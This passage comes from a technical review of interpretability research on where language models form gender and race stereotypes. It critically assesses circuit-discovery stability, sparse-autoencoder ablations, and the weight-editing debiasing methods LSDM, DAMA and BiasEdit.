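If the top edges change with the wording, the stereotype may have no single location, the network may contain several circuits that can each produce it, or the method may rank edges unreliably. Research on other tasks offers evidence for all three explanations.

The case against the method is strong. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) measured the overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number found in either. Changing two settings of an edge-scoring method reduced the index to 0.086 for the same Llama model and task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes a method whose results vary less when researchers draw a new sample of prompts. Even with that method, different sentence templates activated distinct circuits, so bad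 scoring can't explain all of the instability.

Distinct circuits may still perform the same function. In small networks, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found several circuits that each reproduced the network's behaviour without error. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues that circuits found with different inputs can differ in structure but carry out the same computation. By contrast, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that circuits found with different but defensible analysis choices were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* found that alternative circuits are more common when a model's prediction is uncertain. Predictions for stereotype prompts are often uncertain, since many continuations are plausible.

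Overlap alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations. A better test would remove the edges found with one wording while the model processes another. If the bias fell as much as it did with the original wording, the two sets of edges would be functionally similar despite their low overlap. Chandna et al. and Prama et al. compared only the rankings, so their results are weak evidence that stereotypes have no fixed location, particularly for gender, where the edges were fairly stable across wordings.

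Instability in the top edges does not favour the combination account either, because the enrichment account also allows it. On the enrichment account, the early layers add the same gender component to "doctor" whatever follows, but the edges that carry it to the pronoun can depend on the rest of the sentence. A single list of top edges mixes edges at the profession with edges at later words. Measuring overlap separately for each group would show whether only the later edges change.

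### Features for names and professions

A sparse autoencoder offers a finer unit than a neuron or an edge. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's vector as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ · dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, and its strength fᵢ, called a feature, is zero for most words. Ideally, each feature represents one concept, so setting fᵢ to zero removes that concept and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged.

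In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Zhengyang Shan and Aaron Mueller used such features to test whether a model can lose a stereotype and still recognise gender and race from names. They gave Gemma-2-9B lists of eight words and asked it to write a label after each, as in "nurse - Female". Two tasks used 400 first names, 50 for each combination of two genders and four racial groups. In two others, the model had to label 41 professions by gender or race, and in a fifth, by the education they require.

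For each task, they chose 100 features per layer, either by attribution, which estimates a feature's effect on the probability of the label, or by correlation, which measures how closely a feature's activity follows the label. They also tested the features selected by both methods and those selected only by attribution. They set these features to zero at the last token of the name or profession, where the results of subject enrichment should appear, so the experiment tests the subject's representation directly.

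They scored names by accuracy and professions by the KL divergence between the model's labels and an even split:

KL = Σ P(c) · log₂ [ P(c) / R(c) ]

P(c) is the share of answers with label c, and R(c) is ½ for each gender or ¼ for each race. The score is 0 when the labels are evenly split and reaches its maximum (1 for gender, 2 for race) when a profession always receives the same label.

| Features from | Chosen by | Name accuracy | Profession KL |
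|---|---|---|---|
| Race, none removed | – | 94.9% | 0.910 |
| Race of names | Attribution | 92.9% | 0.599 |
| Race of names | Correlation | 95.2% | 1.125 |
| Race of names | Both | 95.1% | 1.784 |
| Race of professions | Attribution | 94.3% | 0.700 |
| Race of professions | Correlation | 81.1% | 1.011 |
| Gender, none removed | – | 87.3% | 0.686 |
| Gender of names | Attribution | 88.0% | 0.644 |
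| Gender of names | Correlation | 87.5% | 0.656 |
| Gender of professions | Attribution | 87.3% | 0.662 |

Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotyping and recognition are mechanistically independent. The best evidence is for race, where removing the attribution features for names cut the KL divergence for professions by 34% and lowered accuracy on names by two points.

The gender result is much weaker than the 6.1% reduction suggests. Most professions didn't change at all, and nearly the whole reduction comes from cook, CEO and supervisor, whose KL fell by 0.59, 0.54 and 0.54. Each profession appeared eight times. The KL is 1 if the model labels the CEO male all eight times, and 0.46 if it does so seven times. One changed label per profession would produce falls of about this size, so the reduction may come from about three labels out of 328.

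The KL divergence also doesn't distinguish between stereotyping particular professions and giving them all the same label. A model that labelled every profession "Male" would have the highest possible score, even though it associated no profession with men more than any other. Removing attribution features had a similar effect on education, making the model answer "Bachelor" for almost everything. The score of 1.784 for race could reflect either a stronger stereotype or a single label for most professions.

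Shan and Mueller report no comparison with removing random features. This comparison matters because a name is often strong evidence of gender or race, while a profession is weak evidence, so any disturbance could change the model's close decisions about professions before its clear ones about names. They interpret the most influential features, which respond to numbers, code and technical terms, as signs of competence that the model links to demographic groups. But their examples come from layers 29 to 39 of 42, when the model is about to write the dash after each word, so these features may instead help it follow the list format. Removing the attribution features raised the perplexity of the output by 70% for the gender of professions but only 3% for the race of names.

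The results are more encouraging on ordinary sentences from the Winogender set by Rudinger and colleagues, which includes 240 sentences in which the pronoun contradicts the profession's usual gender. Removing attribution features for the gender of professions raised accuracy on these from 69.6% to 79.6%, while accuracy on the other 480 stayed at about 82% to 83%. However, removing any of the other three sets of features raised accuracy to between 78.3% and 78.9%, even though one of them, the set chosen by both methods, had not reduced the KL for professions. Without a comparison that removes random features, we can't tell how much of the gain depends on which features are removed.

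The effect also depends on the task. When the model had to write the label first, as in "Female - nurse", removing race features lowered accuracy and increased the bias with every method. Here the researchers removed features at the label, so this was no longer a test of how the model represents the profession.

The race result counts against one version of the enrichment account, in which names and professions share a race component that the model needs for both tasks. Removing that component should have damaged both. The result doesn't rule out separate components for names and professions, like those Christ and colleagues' decoders suggested for gender. It also fits the combination account, because the removed features may have helped later layers identify the profession.

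The education task gives some evidence on this point because it tests a different property of the same professions. Removing attribution features for the race of professions reduced racial bias by 23% but moved the education answers 19% further from US labour statistics. Removing those for gender reduced gender bias by only 3.5% and moved the education answers 34% further away. The features that affected the stereotype therefore also affected the model's answers about the profession itself.

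## Weight editing: changing feed-forward layers and what success shows

Weight editing changes the network's stored numbers, so it affects every later prompt, whereas ablation lasts for a single run. Most edits aimed at stereotypes change the MLP layers, partly because tracing had linked stereotyped completions to those layers and partly because researchers already had methods for rewriting facts in them.

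### The output matrix as a memory

In symbols, with σ for the non-linear function and W for the second matrix, an MLP layer computes

k = σ(W_in · x)

m = W · k

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to use interpretability, calls the weights that determine when a hidden unit responds the "key" and the fixed vector the unit adds the "value". Editing methods apply the same words to the whole layer, where the key is the full vector k of hidden activations, such as the one at "nurse", and the value is the output m that W returns for k.

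If all keys had length one and were at right angles to each other, the matrix W = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ could store a separate value vᵢ for each key kᵢ. Multiplying W by one key would return exactly that key's value, because every other term would be zero.

Suppose that keys and values have only two coordinates. The key for "nurse" is (1, 0) and the key for "carpenter" is (0, 1). The first coordinate of a value represents gender, with negative numbers for female, and the second represents how much of the job is done indoors. If "nurse" returns (−2, 1) and "carpenter" returns (1.5, 0), the rows of W are (−2, 1.5) and (1, 0).

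To make "nurse" neutral without changing where nurses work, an editor wants W to return (0, 1). The simplest edit adds the difference between the new and old values, multiplied by the key:

Δ = (v\* − Wk) · kᵀ

This changes the −2 in W to 0 and leaves the other three numbers alone, so "carpenter" still returns (1.5, 0). But real keys overlap. If the key for "librarian" is (0.8, 0.6), this edit, meant only for "nurse", also moves the gender coordinate of "librarian" from −0.7 to 0.9, which makes it lean male.

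A least-squares edit spreads the error across the occupations, bringing "nurse" close to its new value while keeping "carpenter" and "librarian" close to their old ones.

| Gender coordinate | Nurse | Carpenter | Librarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −2 | 1.5 | −0.7 |
| Simple edit | 0 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Least squares | −0.64 | 1.02 | 0.10 |

The least-squares edit halves the total squared error, from 2.56 to 1.28, but it leaves "nurse" partly female and changes both of the others. Some compromise is unavoidable because the librarian's key is a mixture of the other two keys. Real keys have thousands of coordinates, which makes it easier to change one value without changing the rest.

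### LSDM: new values for 299 occupations

Cai and colleagues built their Least Square Debias Method (LSDM) on this idea, adapting MEMIT, a method for editing many facts at once. It has four steps:

1. The model writes sentences that begin with "The" and an occupation. For each of 299 occupations, the researchers keep 20 sentences after which the model strongly prefers one pronoun. The hidden activations at the occupation's last token are the keys to edit, E.
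2. For each sentence, a search finds an output for layer 8 at that token that makes "he" and "she" equally likely and leaves the probabilities of other words alone. These outputs are the new values, V\*.
3. The weight change Δ minimises ‖(W + Δ)E − V\*‖² + ‖ΔK‖², where K stands for the keys of ordinary text, which the researchers estimate from Wikipedia. The solution is Δ = (V\* − WE)Eᵀ(EEᵀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹.
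4. The method spreads the change over layers 3 to 8, working upwards, so that no single layer has to change much.

In GPT-J, the average gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she" on the templates of Vig and colleagues fell from 23.4 percentage points to 7.5, while the combined probability of the two pronouns barely changed. The paper gives an average reduction of 71.4% over five models and three test sets, but the figures in its table average about 59%. General ability changed little. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can follow a longer passage, GPT-J's accuracy fell from 69.1% to 68.6%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences reduced it to 42.9%.

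The templates contain the same 299 occupations that the researchers edited. For ten gender-neutral occupations left out of the edit, the gap fell by 31% to 38%, compared with 62% to 76% for the edited ones. Cai and colleagues describe the method as weak on occupations unlike those it has edited. Even the reduction for the left-out occupations is ambiguous, because 269 of the 299 edited occupations are male-stereotyped. The edit may push occupations in general towards "she", which would narrow the gap wherever the model prefers "he".

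Cai and colleagues also ran LSDM on higher layers to check their tracing result. The table gives the gap on the templates in percentage points.

| Model | No edit | Bottom layers | Middle layers | Top layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 23.4 | 7.5 | 12.8 | 23.1 |
| Llama 7B | 24.0 | 5.7 | 12.3 | 18.0 |
| Llama 13B | 25.5 | 9.8 | 10.6 | 13.5 |

Editing the bottom layers (3 to 8) worked best in all three models, and Cai and colleagues take this as confirmation that the bias arises there. But LSDM always computes its keys and new values at the occupation's position, and most heads that read the occupation have already done so by the top layers. Prakash and Lee found the stereotyped order at the last position by layer 22 in most LLaMA-2-7B sentences, while the top edit in Llama 7B covers layers 25 to 30. Editing the top layers is therefore too late to affect the pronoun much, wherever the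 association arises. The comparison shows when later positions read the occupation, and both accounts allow this to happen in the middle layers.

On WinoBias, the top edit widened the gap in GPT-J from 19.9 to 28.1 points. This may be because the search has to find an extreme value to affect the pronoun from such a late layer, and the changed matrix then applies to every other word in the text too.

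### DAMA: removing gender before the pronoun

Limisiewicz and colleagues edited the upper layers of LLaMA models with better results. Their method, DAMA (Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation), works with the vectors at the last position of the prompt. For each training prompt, it searches for three layer outputs, one that makes the model continue with "he", one with "she" and one with "they". A statistical method called partial least squares then finds the directions in the layer's normal outputs that go most closely with the differences between these three. If the columns of B are those directions, the new output matrix is

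W′ = [ I − B(BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ ] · W

DAMA removes the same directions from the value of every key, so the layer can no longer write anything along them. In the two-dimensional example, this would set the first row of W to zero, and the layer would return a gender of 0 for every word. LSDM instead assigns new values to particular keys.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers removed 256 of 4,096 dimensions in layers 21 to 29. They tested the edited model on professions they had not used for the edit, using the regression from their tracing experiments. The regression's two coefficients measure how strongly a word's stereotypical and definitional gender affect the difference between p(he) and p(she).

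| Model | Stereotype | Definitional gender | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.235 → −0.005 | 0.320 → 0.038 | 26.1 → 28.9 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.270 → 0.148 | 0.351 → 0.222 | 19.8 → 21.0 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.265 → 0.105 | 0.343 → 0.172 | 20.5 → 19.6 |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.249 → 0.185 | 0.316 → 0.251 | 19.5 → 20.1 |

The stereotype coefficient in the 7B model fell to zero on new professions. A uniform push towards "she" couldn't achieve this, because it would lower the intercept without changing the slope. Bias also fell on other tests, though by less. The gap in WinoBias accuracy between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences fell from 40.3 to 31.5 points, and the StereoSet score for gender fell from 71.9 to 69.3.

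Two baselines that changed the same layers did worse overall. MEMIT reduced the stereotype coefficient only to 0.209, which Limisiewicz and colleagues attribute to its focus on the particular keys it edits. LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, reduced it to 0.144 but raised perplexity to 51.1. Whether these layers look like a good place to edit therefore depends on the method.

DAMA also weakens definitional gender. The training prompts excluded words with definitional gender to protect it, but its coefficient still fell almost in proportion to the stereotype's in every model. In the 13B model, for example, it fell by 37% and the stereotype's by 45%, and in the 65B model the reductions were 21% and 26%. After "The boy stayed up because", the 7B model's probability for "he" dropped from 54% to 9%.

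Part of this is that pronouns became less likely overall. After "The nurse laughed because", "she" fell from 39% to 5% and "he" rose from 4% to 5%. The preference disappeared, but the combined probability of the two pronouns also fell, from 43% to 10%. Because the regression uses differences in probability, making all pronouns less likely lowers both coefficients.

*Dual Debiasing* (2025) presents a successor, 2DAMA, designed to avoid this loss. After "The salesperson laughed because", the edited model should treat the pronouns equally, while after "The king laughed because" it should still strongly favour "he". How far any projection can achieve both depends on how the model represents stereotyped and definitional gender. If "king" and "salesperson" both have a male component along the same direction when they reach the edited layers, removing it for one removes it for the other. Sparing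 "king" requires a direction that carries the stereotype but little definitional gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that static embeddings distinguish words that are gendered by definition from other words, but the circuits of Veloso and Schütze suggest that "sister" and "nurse" influence the pronoun through much of the same circuit. Editing at the occupation is easier, because the edit can target the word "nurse" by its key.

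### BiasEdit: networks that write the edit

Xu and colleagues leave the calculation to small trained networks. In their method, BiasEdit, each editor network receives the gradient of a loss with respect to one layer's weights and returns a change to those weights. The researchers train the editors on StereoSet items with the loss

L = KL(p_s ‖ p_a) + KL(p_a ‖ p_s) + λ · KL(p_u before ‖ p_u after)

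Here p_s, p_a and p_u are the model's probabilities for the sentence with the stereotyped, opposite and unrelated word. The first two terms push the model to give "Girls tend to be more soft than boys" and the version with "determined" the same probability. The last term keeps the probability of the version with "fish" unchanged. Without that term, the language modelling score of GPT-2 medium fell by more than 50 points.

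The table gives StereoSet's stereotype score, where 50 is neutral, and the change in the language modelling score for the gender edits.

| Model | Layers edited | Gender | Race | Religion | Language modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | Last three | 65.6 → 49.4 | 61.6 → 56.3 | 62.6 → 53.6 | −8.8 |
| Gemma 2B | Second to last | 69.3 → 48.6 | 64.2 → 55.9 | 62.4 → 47.4 | −4.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Last three | 70.2 → 46.2 | 65.0 → 51.5 | 56.1 → 50.4 | −8.8 |
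| Llama-3-8B | Last two | 72.3 → 49.2 | 65.0 → 53.5 | 60.9 → 51.1 | −13.4 |

One set of editors handles all three kinds of bias, which neither LSDM nor DAMA attempts. But the paper understates the harm, which it describes as little to none. Llama-3-8B preferred the unrelated word to a meaningful one more often after editing, with the share of such comparisons rising from about 4% to 18%. Accuracy on BoolQ, a reading comprehension test, fell from 70.0% to 65.2%, though most other results on general tests changed by less than two points.

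The scores also don't measure how well an edit carries over to new sentences, because the editors compute an edit from the test sentences and the researchers then score the edited model on those same sentences. Xu and colleagues tried a harder test in which synonyms replaced the words that fill the gap. For gender, however, the unedited models were already close to neutral on this test, with scores between 45 and 53, so there was little bias to remove. Editing moved Mistral-7B away from neutral, from 48.2 to 58.2. Llama-3-8B scored 72.3 with the original words and 45.4 with synonyms, which suggests that much of the original score depends on the particular words.

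*Projective Methods for Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Language Models* (Dawkins, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can happen in BERT, using StereoSet's two-sentence items. After a sentence about men, BERT finds "They are considered aggressive" a more plausible continuation than "They cry a lot", and StereoSet counts this preference as stereotyped. But BERT has the same preference after the matching sentence about women. An edit that made the two continuations equally likely, as BiasEdit's loss is designed to do, would improve the score without changing any association with gender.

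The same study gives reason not to generalise from one test to another. Dawkins and colleagues removed gender directions from BERT's internal vectors without changing its weights, then compared results on StereoSet with those on a task where a fine-tuned model judges whether "The woman prepared a pie" follows from "The doctor prepared a pie". Less bias on one test did not reliably go with less bias on the other.

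BiasEdit also compares edits at different layers, and the best layers to edit are not those where tracing found the strongest effect. In GPT-2 medium, tracing had pointed mainly to early MLP layers at the words for gender and race. But edits to the first three layers damaged language modelling much more than edits to the last three, especially in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Xu and colleagues suggest that changes in early layers grow as they pass through the rest of the network. This would explain the damage, but it doesn't show where the association arises. The last layers are also where an edit can most easily make "soft" less likely regardless of whom the sentence is about.

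### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

In LLaMA 7B, LSDM reduced the preference by editing layers 3 to 8, and DAMA reduced it by editing layers 21 to 29. If a successful edit showed where the stereotype arises, it would have to arise in both sets of layers. That is possible, but the network's additive structure could also explain why both edits worked.

Under the combination account, LSDM could succeed by editing early layers that did not contribute to the stereotype. Suppose "nurse" has no gender component and a late MLP layer at the last position adds −2 to the logit difference D ("he" minus "she"). LSDM searches for any output at "nurse" that balances the pronouns, so it may find one that contains a male component worth +2. Attention heads would carry this component to the last position, where it would cancel the −2. Later layers can use such a signal, since Ahsan and colleagues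 changed the pronoun by inserting the output for "prostate" at an occupation.

A late edit can likewise block a bias that begins early. Suppose the early layers do give "nurse" a female component, attention carries it to the last position, where it contributes −0.3 to D, and late MLP layers amplify it by adding another −1.7. Removing gender from the output of those late layers changes D from −2.0 to −0.3, which nearly eliminates the preference but leaves its source at "nurse" intact.

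It isn't clear that DAMA works even in this way. Prakash and Lee never reversed the pronoun by swapping the outputs of late MLP layers in LLaMA-2-7B, so these layers don't normally seem to supply most of the preference. Limisiewicz and colleagues edited an earlier model, but the contrast suggests that DAMA does more than remove what these layers usually contribute. Removing 256 directions from nine layers may also interfere with gender information that attention has already delivered.

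### Testing the link with facts

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing predicts where an edit will work. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and measured, for each fact and layer, how much of the answer's probability returned when they restored the MLP outputs around that layer. They then replaced each true answer with a false one at nine layers, using ROME, Meng and colleagues' method for rewriting a single fact in one MLP layer. One edit, for example, moves the Autonomous University of Madrid from Spain to Sweden. They measured an edit's success by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a share of the maximum possible increase.

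Edits were not more successful at layers with larger tracing effects, which is where they should work best if facts are easiest to change where they are stored. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

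One reason for such a weak link is that ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation between facts for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found a similarly weak link with three other editing methods, with paraphrased prompts and with GPT-2 XL. They also made the editing task more like tracing, by erasing the fact, strengthening it, or making the model produce the right answer from a noisy subject. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance. It did best with the noisy subject, the input that tracing itself uses.

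Their explanation is that an edit in one layer can override information that accumulates in others, so many layers could store a fact even though only some do. Tracing measures where a representation carries information, which can differ from where an edit is effective, so they don't conclude that tracing is wrong. Tracing had also correctly pointed to the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

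The study covers facts in two older models, and stereotypes may behave differently. Still, it weakens the argument from LSDM, which relies on the finding that, on average, the tracing effect peaks in the bottom layers and edits work best there. Meng and colleagues had found a similar agreement for facts, but it disappeared when Hase and colleagues compared tracing and editing one fact at a time. The equivalent test for stereotypes would compare the tracing effect with the success of the edit for each occupation and layer. Neither Cai and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues report this test.

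### An edit that would be better evidence

We can learn more about the source of a stereotype from an edit that can remove a gender component but not add one. A researcher could estimate a gender direction from words such as "mother" and "father", then subtract the part along that direction from each occupation's old value to get its new value. The researcher could then use the least-squares formula to install these new values in the early MLP layers, with "actress" and "king" among the keys to preserve.

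The most informative result would be the edit's effect on occupations that weren't used to make it. Cancelling a late lookup takes a different correction for each occupation, such as +2 for a nurse and −1.5 for a carpenter, and an edit can't contain the right correction for an occupation it has never used. Applying the same correction to every occupation would weaken the stereotype for one group and strengthen it for the other. If the edit brought new female-stereotyped and new male-stereotyped occupations to the same D, the simplest explanation would be that the early layers had been giving all of them a component along a shared direction. LSDM's results on ten neutral occupations can't show this, because the test measures the size of the gap but not which pronoun the model prefers.

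The effect should also hold in sentences unlike those used for the edit. LSDM and DAMA search for values that produce the desired pronouns after particular prompts, so those values may depend on features of the prompts. A component that belongs to "nurse" itself should matter equally after "said that", in a question about the nurse's gender, and in a story that mentions the nurse several sentences earlier.

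Finally, the edit should preserve the model's other information about nurses. None of the three methods has been tested for this. LAMBADA, BoolQ and the other benchmarks measure general ability, and a model could pass them after losing most of its information about nurses. The Iso score of Huang and colleagues would test for this loss, because it measures whether an occupation's other attributes survive a change. If "hospital" disappeared along with "she", the edit might have worked by making the occupation unrecognisable, which both accounts predict would weaken the stereotype.
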